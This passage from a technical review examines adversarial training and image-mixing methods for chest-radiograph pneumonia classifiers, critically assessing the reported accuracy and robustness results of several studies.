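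The linear classifier from the earlier example gave a pneumonia image a score of 0.80, and an attack with ε = 0.005 lowered it to 0.25. The first term, the error on the clean image, is then 0.22, and the divergence is 0.68. The total loss for this image is 0.90 with β = 1 and 4.30 with β = 6, a common setting in work on photographs. Raising β from 1 to 6 reduces the clean error's share of the loss from about a quarter to about a twentieth.

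β therefore trades accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. At β = 0 the method reduces to ordinary training. As β grows, the network gains more from giving similar scores to similar images, and the cheapest way to do that perfectly is to give every image the same score. For a rare finding this is a real danger. If 2.4% of images show pneumonia, a network that scores every image 0.024 has an average clean loss of only 0.11. It can gain at most that much by telling the images apart, and a large β can easily outweigh the gain.

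Neither Han and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues used TRADES, so their results give no guidance on which β would suit radiographs.

### Why accuracy on clean images tends to fall

Han and colleagues explain the cost of adversarial training by expanding the worst-case loss around the unaltered image:

*L*(*x* + δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + δ* · ∇ₓ*L* + ½ δ*ᵀ *H* δ*

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second contains the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the pixels change. For an L∞ attack that moves every pixel by ε in the worst direction, this term equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The third contains *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Adversarial training is roughly ordinary training with a penalty on slope and curvature, which smooths the loss around each training image.

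In the linear example, the ordinary loss is 0.22, the gradient term adds 0.50 and the curvature term adds another 0.50, for a total of 1.23. The true loss after the attack is 1.40, so the expansion captures most of the increase in loss, though it becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

The same example shows why smoothing can reduce accuracy. Suppose a pixel is on average slightly brighter in pneumonia images than in the rest. An attacker can darken it by ε in every pneumonia image and brighten it by ε in every other image, which removes any difference up to 2ε. With ε = 0.005, a cue fainter than about 2.5 grey levels becomes useless under attack, and adversarial training drives its weight towards zero. Ordinary training would keep it, because thousands of faint cues can add up to an accurate score, but an attack exploits this same addition. Han and colleagues call such cues "non-robust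 but useful features" and argue that over-smoothing makes the network insensitive to them.

Han and colleagues also compared the activity of different layers in their networks. After standard adversarial training, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried nearly the same information, as if the network had become shallower. After ordinary training, distant layers resembled one another much less. This fits the smoothing account but doesn't show that the similarity causes the loss of accuracy. They say only that it may be part of the reason.

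The amount of accuracy lost to adversarial training varies a good deal. Rao and colleagues found almost no loss on CheXpert, where the mean AUC on clean images was 0.876 after adversarial training and 0.878 after ordinary training. Under a PGD attack on the adversarially trained network itself, the AUC was 0.807. They do not state the perturbation budget for that test, so this figure should not be compared with their result for an ordinary network under attack. The AUC fell sharply as they enlarged the perturbation, and above ε = 0.03 they got better results by also scrambling and denoising the pixels before classification. Pneumonia was not among their six labels, so the small loss of accuracy may not hold for it.

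### Accuracy on Stanford and NIH radiographs

Han and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pneumonia and on images from another institution. They trained three ResNet-50 models on the 191,027 frontal CheXpert radiographs, shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and dual batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation is a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network. During training, it subtracts each signal's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Clean and perturbed images produce signals with different means, so a single set of normalisation values is a compromise between them. Dual normalisation uses one set for clean images and another for perturbed images, and shares all other weights. Training lowers the sum of the losses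 on clean and perturbed images.

The usual form of adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on two small datasets, one of 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans and the other of 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. The loss was smaller on the full CheXpert set, and dual normalisation removed most of it. To test the effect of the amount of data, Han and colleagues repeated the CheXpert training with 1% and 10% of the images. For an enlarged heart, oedema and pneumothorax, the network with single normalisation did little better with all the images than with a tenth of them, whereas the one with dual normalisation kept improving.

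They report no significant difference in AUC, sensitivity or specificity between the ordinary network and the one with dual normalisation. But the Stanford test set had only 202 images, and they counted a difference as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.001, so a test could easily miss a loss of accuracy that would matter to a hospital.

For pneumonia, both adversarially trained networks gave less accurate and less stable results than the ordinary one. Han and colleagues suggest that the disease was too rare in the training data, since only 2.4% of CheXpert is positive for pneumonia. But they also counted uncertain labels as positive for every finding except consolidation, so the radiologist was unsure in about three quarters of their "positive" pneumonia images. These doubtful labels may have done as much harm as the rarity of the disease, because adversarial training requires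 the network to give the same label to slightly altered versions of an image, which reinforces the error when the label is wrong.

The small test set may also have contributed to the instability. If 2.4% of its 202 images showed pneumonia, it held about five cases, and a change in the ranking of one of them could move the AUC by as much as 0.2. Han and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the test images 10,000 times, so the bars reflect variation from the choice of test images, not from retraining the network.

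Han and colleagues ran a much larger external test on 22,433 radiographs from 6,187 patients in the NIH collection, ChestX-ray8, none of which they had used in training. Dual normalisation again gave better results than single normalisation and came close to ordinary training without surpassing it. The adversarially trained network was slightly worse than the ordinary one for an enlarged heart, oedema and collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis).

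Han and colleagues conclude that robust models can generalise well to external data, but their results suggest that robustness to changes of about one grey level brought no visible advantage at the second institution and a small disadvantage for some findings. They offer two explanations: pixel intensities are distributed differently in the two datasets, and robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. The first is important because brightness or contrast can easily differ between hospitals by more than the small changes allowed in training.

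### The path a new radiograph takes

A network with dual normalisation is in effect two networks that share most of their weights. In a hospital, each radiograph has to go through one set of normalisation values or the other, and nobody knows whether someone has tampered with it. The choice matters because, according to Han and colleagues, the less smooth loss on the clean path preserves accuracy, while robustness arises on the path for perturbed images. The layers on that second path also show the same loss of complexity as in a network with single normalisation.

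Han and colleagues do not state in their methods which path produced the reported AUCs. Xie and colleagues, whose work on photographs they follow, use only the clean path at test time. If Han and colleagues did the same, their AUCs come from the path that they do not describe as robust. In their main demonstration of robustness, they report that PGD attacks only slightly reduced the performance of an "adversarially trained" model, without mentioning the path or dual normalisation.

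The paper shows that one path matches ordinary accuracy and the other resists attack, but it does not show that either path does both. Measuring the AUC of the clean path under an attack computed on that path, and the AUC of the other path on unaltered images, would settle this. If the clean path were nearly as fragile as an ordinary network, dual normalisation would use perturbed images to train an accurate classifier but give the hospital using it little protection against attack.

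A hospital that sent only suspicious images to the robust model would need a reliable way to detect perturbations. An attacker who knew about the detector could design perturbations to fool both it and the classifier.

### What clearer saliency maps show

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it affects the network's output. Han and colleagues computed theirs directly from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Six radiologists rated the maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (the highlighted areas have no relation to the disease) to 5 (the map points clearly to the disease).

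| Training | Radiographs | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial, single normalisation | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, dual normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The improvement on radiographs is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The best maps were still mediocre, averaging 2.69 on a scale where 2 means a "doubtful" moderate correlation and 3 means a definite but partial one.

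To test whether any altered training image would have the same effect, Han and colleagues also trained networks on radiographs with random noise and had one radiologist rate 100 maps from each. The average ratings were 1.14 for weak noise and 1.35 for noise ten times stronger, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Worst-case perturbations therefore had a larger effect than random noise, although one radiologist's ratings are weak evidence.

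Part of the improvement follows from the training objective. The gradient term in the expansion above penalizes the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to leave a few large values and many near zero. A map drawn from such a gradient will look cleaner than the noisy map of an ordinary network. The remaining hot spots also often lie on the disease, which is more surprising and more useful.

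The ratings do not measure accuracy, and the classifier was no more accurate for pneumonia. They also do not show that it ignored misleading cues, since a network can respond to both an opacity and a printed marker in the corner. Researchers would have to remove or move the marker to see whether the score changes. Han and colleagues did not test whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the maps, and they describe this as an open question.

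### Single-step training on COVID-19 images

Yang, Bennett and Duncan (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training*, report a much better result. They trained 21 networks to classify radiographs as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal, using 33,920 images from ten sources. They then retrained the best network from each of six design families adversarially. They used FGSM with ε = 0.02, about five grey levels, in both training and testing. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over 15 rounds of training.

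| Network | Ordinary, clean images | Ordinary, FGSM images | Adversarial, clean images | Adversarial, FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2S | 97.0 | 64.6 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 93.9 | 45.7 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Xception | 95.2 | 47.0 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ResNet50V2 | 94.2 | 69.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| VGG19 | 94.4 | 51.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| DenseNet201 | 95.3 | 61.2 | 96.2 | 94.8 |

The attack was too weak to support what these figures suggest, that adversarial training gives almost complete protection with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The ordinary networks still classified between 46% and 69% of the FGSM images correctly, whereas Finlayson and colleagues reduced a pneumothorax classifier to 0% with 20 steps of PGD at the same nominal budget. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that a stronger attack would have lowered the accuracy of Yang and colleagues'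 networks much further.

Testing with the same single-step method used in training makes the problem worse. A network can lower its loss on FGSM images by becoming stable around each image, or by developing a loss so sharply curved that one large step along the gradient misses the places where the loss is high. In the second case it resists FGSM but still fails against PGD, which follows the curve in small steps. The VGG19 did slightly better on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The difference is within the margin of error, but an attack close to the worst case should lower accuracy. A PGD test would show which explanation is right. *Enhancing COVID-19 classification of X-ray images with hybrid deep transfer learning models* also retrains its classifier, a ResNet18, on FGSM images.

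Yang and colleagues also compared heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions that most affect a network's output. They report that the maps of the adversarially trained networks were sharper, lay more within the lungs and agreed better with the infected areas outlined by radiologists. They judged this by eye and acknowledge that they had no numerical measure of agreement. They looked only at COVID-19 images that the networks had classified correctly, and took most of their examples from the VGG19 network, which they had chosen for its coherent maps.

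In one of those examples, both the ordinary and the adversarially trained VGG19 used a shortcut, highlighting text printed in the corner of the radiograph as evidence of COVID-19. The adversarially trained network also gave weight to the lungs, which is an improvement, but it still used the text. Perturbations limited to five grey levels cannot erase white letters on a dark background, so adversarial training never exposed the network to versions of such radiographs without the text.

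### Universal perturbations

PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image, so the attack takes less computation. For the linear classifier, the worst change depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same pattern lowers the score of every pneumonia image.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested whether retraining protects against these patterns. They fine-tuned an Inception V3 network on 1,800 of the Guangzhou radiographs, half normal and half with pneumonia, and it classified 97.6% of 540 others correctly. They then computed a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 4% of the average image's norm, or about five grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. This perturbation changed the network's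 answer on 81.7% of the test images, while a random pattern of the same size changed 2.4%.

To retrain the network, they computed ten universal perturbations, added one at random to half of the training images, and trained for five more passes through the data. They then computed a new perturbation against the updated network to see whether the attack still worked, and repeated the cycle five times. Accuracy on clean images did not decrease, and the share of answers the perturbation changed dropped from 81.7% to 46.7%.

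After the fifth cycle, the attacked network called most images normal, so it would have missed most of the pneumonia. In a test set with equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images, a network that gives every image the same answer will change about half of its answers. The apparent partial success therefore came from retraining a classifier that was usually wrong under attack into one that was uninformative.

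The defence worked better against a smaller perturbation, of 2%, designed to make the network answer "pneumonia". Before retraining, this perturbation succeeded on about 95% of images. Afterwards, the network called about 50% of the images pneumonia, the share expected without an attack.

The same group had published a better result a few weeks earlier with COVID-Net, an open-source network that distinguishes COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal radiographs. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, report that the same kind of retraining reduced the error rate under a universal attack from 87.4% to 22.1%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 90%. The retrained network still misclassified 51 of the 231 test images under attack, including 45 of the 100 images of other pneumonia.

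These experiments are evidence against one training method more than against adversarial training as Madry and colleagues defined it. A network that withstood every perturbation within a budget would also withstand a universal one of that size, since the budget allows that fixed pattern too. Hirano and colleagues instead trained against ten ready-made patterns at a time, so an attacker could then search for a new one. PGD training recomputes the attack for every batch, which leaves fewer perturbations that the network has not learned to resist. It still protects only within the budget used in training, so the 1.3 grey levels that Han and colleagues chose would not guarantee protection against a pattern of five grey levels.

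### Images that a diffusion model has redrawn

Some attacks do not limit how much the pixels can change. The attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It adds noise to a compressed version of a real radiograph, and the model reconstructs the image guided by a short prompt. One word of the prompt is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the numerical representation of the text until the reconstructed radiograph misleads the classifier, without changing the image generator or the classifier. The result differs from the original in many small, coherent ways and has less of the visible speckle that FGSM and PGD can leave.

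Pal and colleagues tested adversarial training against this attack on an EfficientNet that classifies 15 findings. Its AUC on clean images was 0.799 before retraining. They added attacked images to the training set in two proportions and measured the AUC under four attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
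|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| 50% adversarial images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| 75% adversarial images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Retraining improved performance against every attack, and using more adversarial images improved it further. Against the diffusion attack, retraining gave an AUC of 0.536, compared with 0.458 for blurring the images before classification and 0.465 for compressing them. But 0.536 is barely better than guessing, and even against PGD the retrained network performed far worse than the original had on clean images. Pal and colleagues give no AUC on clean images after retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining made the network worse at classifying them.

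The original label is also less certain to apply when the attack has no pixel budget. A clinician compared the images and judged the diagnosis unchanged in 95.9% of those made to fool a classifier for atelectasis alone, but in only 73.8% of those made to fool the classifier for many diseases. In about a quarter of the second group, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, so if the classifier's answer changed, the new answer may have been correct. Training the classifier to keep the old label on such images would train it to miss real findings. Developers would therefore need radiologists to check the labels of generated radiographs before training on them, which PGD with a budget of one grey level does not require.

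## Training on mixed images

In mixing-based training, developers blend or paste together several images, or several altered versions of one image, and train the network on the result. This changes images much more than adversarial training, which alters an image so little that its label still applies. Two well-known methods, mixup and CutMix, combine images of different patients, so they must also combine the labels. AugMix combines altered versions of one patient's image and keeps its label. None of the three requires an attack during training, so they need far less computation than PGD training.

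### Combining two patients

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed drawing two training images at random and averaging them pixel by pixel, along with their labels:

*x̃* = λ*x*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*x*ⱼ

*ỹ* = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*y*ⱼ

The training program draws the proportion λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used for some ImageNet networks, about two thirds of the blends take at least 90% from one of the two images. As α approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary training.

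If λ is 0.7, the first radiograph shows pneumonia and the second is clear, the target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The binary cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.61, when the network's score is also 0.7. At a score of 0.99, it is 1.39. The blended image shows two overlapping rib cages, one fainter than the other. An opacity that was 40 grey levels brighter than the lung around it is only 28 levels brighter in the blend, provided the second image is uniformly bright in that area.

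Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, considered such blends unnatural and replaced a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle of another:

*x̃* = **M** ⊙ *x*_A + (1 − **M**) ⊙ *x*_B

*ỹ* = λ*y*_A + (1 − λ)*y*_B

The mask **M** is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Each side of the rectangle is √(1 − λ) times the corresponding side of the image, so the rectangle covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image's area. For λ = 0.7 and an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the rectangle measures about 123 × 123 pixels. The target is again 0.7 if only the first image shows pneumonia.

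### Small findings and several labels

Weighting labels by area makes sense for photographs in which the object fills much of the frame, but pneumonia may occupy only a small part of a radiograph. Suppose the only consolidation, a region where fluid has replaced the air, measures 40 × 40 pixels, about 3% of the image, and starts 60 pixels from the left edge and 110 from the top. If the 123 × 123 patch always lies entirely inside the image, it covers all of the consolidation in more than 40% of its possible positions. If the patch comes from a clear radiograph, the mixed image then shows no pneumonia, but its target is still 0.7.

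The opposite error occurs when the patch comes from the pneumonia image. If the patch contains the whole consolidation, the new image has a target of only 0.3. If the patch misses the consolidation, the target is still 0.3, although the new image shows no disease. A radiologist would label the first image 1 and the second 0.

Mixup weakens a finding but never hides it entirely. A dense consolidation blended with a clear lung looks like a faint opacity. Some real patients with faint opacities are labeled 1, so the network receives different targets for similar images. Researchers call such collisions manifold intrusion, and *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) mentions an adaptive version of mixup designed to prevent them.

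The dilution is worse because pneumonia is rare. If 2.4% of images have the label, as in CheXpert, a random partner for a pneumonia image lacks it 97.6% of the time. Both images have the label in only about 0.06% of random pairs, so the target is almost never exactly 1. Mixing therefore lowers the targets for pneumonia images, although the average target across all images stays at 2.4%.

Images with several labels are a further problem because both methods apply the same λ to every finding. Suppose the first radiograph shows pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and the second shows oedema. With λ = 0.7, the targets are 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.7 for the enlarged heart and 0.3 for oedema. But a CutMix patch low in one lung might cover the pneumonia, leave the heart untouched and bring in too little of the oedema to recognise. Accurate targets would then be 0, 1 and 0, which no value of λ can produce.

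### Attempts to make the mixtures more realistic

Several variants choose the patch or the label more carefully. SnapMix guides the mixing with maps of the regions that influence a network's answer, while KeepMix and KeepMask preserve the outlines of organs. *Vision Transformer-based Model for Severity Quantification of Lung Pneumonia* (2023) describes three others. Attentive CutMix replaces the regions that a network finds most informative, PuzzleMix also uses information about which regions matter, and TransMix weights the labels by a vision transformer's attention instead of by area. Methods guided by a network inherit its errors, so if the network responds to printed text in the corner, they will treat the text as the important region.

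The severity study compared these three variants with plain mixup and CutMix, and plain CutMix gave the lowest error. However, the task was to score how severe the pneumonia was rather than to detect it. Mixing suits severity scoring better than detection because a severity score can reflect how much of the lung the disease occupies.

In *GeMix*, Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues (2025) replaced pixel blending with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained the GAN on 30,000 chest CT slices showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal lungs. To create a training image, they picked one class at random and drew proportions that favoured it, such as 50% COVID-19, 25% other pneumonia and 25% normal. The GAN then generated a slice from those proportions, which also served as the slice's label.

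The classifiers were trained on 24,000 real slices, with or without 30,000 mixed ones, and tested on 3,000 other slices. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

| Network | Real slices only | Real and mixup | Real and GeMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.921 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.902 |

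GeMix did better than mixup in all three cases, but it clearly beat training on real slices alone only with the ResNet-50. Carlesso and colleagues write that adding mixup consistently lowered performance, but the ResNet-50 result contradicts this. The comparison favours GeMix because the researchers drew the GAN's training slices separately from the classifiers' slices, so the generated images may have contained information from thousands of labelled slices that the other classifiers never saw.

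The slices measured only 128 × 128 pixels, and no clinician checked whether a generated slice showed the mixture in its label. Even a realistic slice with the proportions above might look like a plain case of COVID-19, and its label should then be 100% COVID-19. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about radiographs, which superimpose structures that a CT slice shows separately.

### Smoother scores and less confident ones

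Despite these label errors, mixing often improves accuracy on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%. An ordinary network's prediction can change abruptly between two training images, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attribute the improvement to mixup making that change gradual. Mixing images only within the same class did not bring the same gains, so mixing different labels seems to matter.

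Mixup also makes it harder to memorise wrong labels, which would be useful for radiographs labelled by text-mining software. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, ordinary training ended with a test error of 44.6%, compared with 12.7% for mixup with α = 32. Labelling software, however, repeatedly misreads the same kinds of phrase rather than making random mistakes, and mixing two images does not correct an error that recurs in similar reports. Mixed labels also add noise. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), networks trained with mixup for very long can start to get worse, possibly because they learn useful features first and fit the noise in the mixed labels later.

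*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how mixup affects confidence, using a logistic classifier with one input variable. A quarter of the cases at *x* = −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at *x* = 1. Ordinary training gives scores of exactly 0.25 and 0.75. Mixup with α = 1 fits a slightly flatter curve, so its scores no longer match the observed frequencies. Solving for the best slope gives a score of about 0.748 at *x* = 1. If all cases at *x* = 1 were positive and all those at *x* = −1 negative, ordinary training would push the scores ever closer to 1 and 0, while mixup would stop at about 0.97 and 0.03.

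Scores can become less extreme without becoming more informative. Yun and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence could separate familiar images from images unlike any in its training set. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the AUC for this task was 0.873 with ordinary training, 0.944 with CutMix and 0.493 with mixup, which is no better than guessing. A hospital that relied on low confidence to flag unfamiliar radiographs might therefore miss many of them if its network were trained with mixup.

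*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the error on the original training data, but proves that it does minimise this error under mild conditions. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on how the classes are positioned relative to one another, and results on photographs may not hold for radiographs, where two classes can differ by a single faint patch.

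### Weak protection against strong attacks

Early tests suggested that mixing also protects against some adversarial perturbations, but barely against multi-step attacks computed on the network itself. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet with changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel. Compared with ordinary training, mixup reduced the error from 90.7% to 75.2% under FGSM, the single-step attack, but only from 99.9% to 99.6% under a ten-step version. When the ten-step perturbations were computed on a different network, mixup reduced the error from 57.3% to 40.9%.

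Yun and colleagues report that accuracy under FGSM was 8.2% with ordinary training, 24.4% with mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. They tested no stronger attack, so these figures do not show whether CutMix would resist one.

Mixup fails because it smooths the network's output only along the lines from each radiograph to other radiographs, but an attacker may change the image in any direction. The most damaging change is usually a fine speckle that doesn't look like any patient's chest. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) introduced a variant that blends the signals inside the network. The variant improved robustness to FGSM but not significantly to PGD, and the paper gives the same explanation for these results.

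In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) expanded the mixup loss much as Han and colleagues expanded the adversarial one. They found that mixup is roughly ordinary training with penalties on slope and curvature. For logistic regression, they proved that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate worst-case loss within a certain radius of each image. Lowering the mixup loss therefore limits the damage an attack within that radius can do.

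For a linear classifier, that radius is at most α/(2α + 1) of an image's distance from the decision boundary, where the score is 0.5. That is a third of the distance for α = 1 and a seventh for α = 0.2. In the earlier linear example, changing every pixel by 0.0028 lowers the pneumonia score from 0.80 to 0.5. The theorem would cover changes of up to about 0.0009, a quarter of a grey level. An attack that small can lower the classifier's confidence but cannot reverse its answer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim protection only against small attacks and leave multi-step attacks to future work.

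### Mixing altered versions of one image

AugMix avoids mixed labels by starting from a single image. The program makes three altered copies, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of grey levels. It then averages the copies with random weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ that add up to 1, and blends the result with the original:

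*x*_augmix = *m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · [*w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*c*₃(*x*)]

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the chains of operations, and *m* is another random proportion. Applying many operations in a row would soon make an image unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short chains adds variety while keeping the image close to the original.

The program does this twice for each image and trains the network on

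*L*(*y*, *p*) + γ · JS(*p*; *p*₁; *p*₂)

where *p* is the network's output for the original, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its outputs for the two mixtures. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much the three outputs disagree. To calculate it, the program takes the average of the three, computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each output from that average, and averages the results. It is 0 if all three scores are equal. The weight γ sets how strongly the network should prefer consistent scores to accurate ones.

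Keeping the label is safer than mixing two labels only if the operations preserve the finding. Reducing 256 grey levels to 16 can merge values up to 15 levels apart, which might erase a faint opacity. Developers would need to check the operations on radiographs because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for photographs.

AugMix handled corrupted photographs much better than the other methods. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The table gives the average error rates.

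| Training | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| Adversarial | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 12.5 | 38.3 |

To make the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including contrast and brightness changes, so the result is evidence that training on one set of changes can help with others. Adversarial training helped only slightly, although PGD training protects against strong attacks far better than any kind of mixing does.

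### What mixing could do for an unfamiliar hospital

Robustness to blurred photographs is very different from accuracy at a new hospital. Mixing images from one hospital produces only combinations of that hospital's patients, machines and labels. Mixup also leaves many shortcuts intact. If a printed marker appears only on pneumonia images, a blend with λ = 0.7 shows the marker at 70% of its brightness and has a target of 0.7, so the marker still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix would weaken this correlation slightly, because a patch either covers a corner marker or leaves it visible, whatever the value of λ.

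Mixing could be more useful if it changed the appearance of an image without changing its label. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) tested methods of this kind on breast-mass detectors, using five groups of images from sources absent from training. One method, RandConv, applies random filters that change fine texture but preserve larger shapes, and blends the result with the original. Another imitates an unfamiliar source by mixing the "style" of two training images, as captured by the network's lower layers. For pneumonia, a comparable experiment would train the same network on CheXpert with and without mixing and compare the AUC and calibration on MIMIC-CXR. Fine texture may matter more for pneumonia than for breast masses, since a network discouraged from using it could miss a faint infiltrate.

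### Combining AugMix with adversarial training

AugMix helps against corruption and adversarial training helps against attacks, so several groups have tried to combine them. *AugRmixAT* (2022) mixes different images together in the same way, but separately, for the originals, their AugMix versions and their PGD versions. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) attacks each altered copy of an image before comparing the network's outputs. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), by Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, tested two combinations on medical images. Two of these researchers had proposed the first, RobustAugMix, in 2022. The second, robust training with data augmentation (RTDA), modifies RobustAugMix.

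Both methods use the worst-case perturbation δ* from the min-max objective of adversarial training. Each minimises the sum of its two terms in the table, where *g* is a random alteration of the image.

| Method | Error on the label | Disagreement between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | γ · JS(*f*(*x*); *f*(*g*₁(*x*)); *f*(*g*₂(*x*))) |
| RobustAugMix | *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | γ · JS(*f*(*x*); *f*(*g*(*x*)); *f*(*x* + δ*)) |
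| RTDA | *L*(*y*, *f*(*x* + δ*)) | γ · JS(*f*(*x*); *f*(*g*(*x*)); *f*(*x* + δ*)) |

RobustAugMix and RTDA differ only in which image's output they compare with the correct label. RobustAugMix uses the clean image, as TRADES does, and the attacked image affects training only through the disagreement term. RTDA uses the attacked image.

Suppose a pneumonia image scores 0.80 when clean, 0.75 after an alteration and 0.25 under attack. The disagreement is 0.13 for both methods, but the error on the label is 0.22 for RobustAugMix and 1.39 for RTDA. If the attack lowered the score to 0.01 instead, the disagreement would rise only to 0.32, and it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. RTDA's error would rise to 4.61, while RobustAugMix's would stay at 0.22. RTDA therefore penalizes the network much more for misclassifying attacked images. This addresses a weakness of RobustAugMix, which gave up some accuracy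 under attack to keep its accuracy on clean images.

### The RTDA experiments

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used 6,432 radiographs in three classes (COVID-19, pneumonia and normal) and set aside 20% for testing. They compared RTDA with ordinary training, adversarial training, a version of it with both clean and attacked images, training with contrast changes, AugMix and RobustAugMix. For each method, they trained five ResNet18 networks for 40 passes through the data. They used PGD with 7 steps in training and 20 in testing, and measured robustness to attack by accuracy and to higher contrast by the Brier score.

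Adversarial training gave the highest accuracy under strong attacks, and RTDA was no more than 3 to 5 percentage points behind. RTDA did better than the other three methods that trained on contrast changes. None of the methods that trained on attacked images lost accuracy on clean radiographs.

The order was different on high-contrast images. The Brier score worsened for ordinarily trained networks and for both versions of adversarial training without contrast changes. Contrast training and AugMix handled the change best. Only RTDA combined a low Brier score on both clean and high-contrast images with high accuracy under attack. Adversarial training alone gave robustness to small worst-case perturbations but not to an ordinary change of contrast, which is evidence that its robustness does not carry over automatically.

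RTDA's success is less informative because the high-contrast change appeared in both training and testing, and the networks that handled it were the ones trained on it. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that their AugMix networks were trained on two high-contrast versions of each image, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately kept contrast changes out of AugMix training. The experiment also lacks a network trained on attacked and high-contrast images without the disagreement term. Such a network might have done as well as RTDA, so the benefit may come from the extra images rather than the new objective.

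For the same reason, the study provides no direct evidence about new hospitals. Its high-contrast test images, like blurred ones, leave the patients, labels and disease frequency unchanged. Developers also cannot usually train on a new hospital's exact changes in advance. The result is more relevant to a hospital that already knows how a new machine will alter its images.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues set ε to 2 for attacks on the radiographs, the point at which the ordinary network began to lose accuracy, but do not state the norm or pixel scale. For an L∞ norm on the 0–255 scale, the budget would be 2 grey levels per pixel. For an L2 norm on single-channel images with values from 0 to 1, it would be about 2.3 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The attack's 20 steps may also be too few. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), the accuracy of one network trained on photographs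 with both mixup and adversarial training fell from 45.0% under 10 steps of PGD to 36.4% under 1,000, while a rival method lost only 2 points. A longer attack on the radiographs could therefore widen or reverse a gap of 3 to 5 points.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that training methods ranked differently on each type of image. On mammograms, RTDA resisted attacks better than adversarial training over most of the range tested. On lung ultrasound, adversarial training was more robust, and RTDA lost some accuracy on clean images. RTDA still classified more than 70% of the ultrasound images correctly under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for RobustAugMix. However, AugMix and RobustAugMix were more robust to changes in contrast.

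## Differences between hospitals and the shortcuts they create

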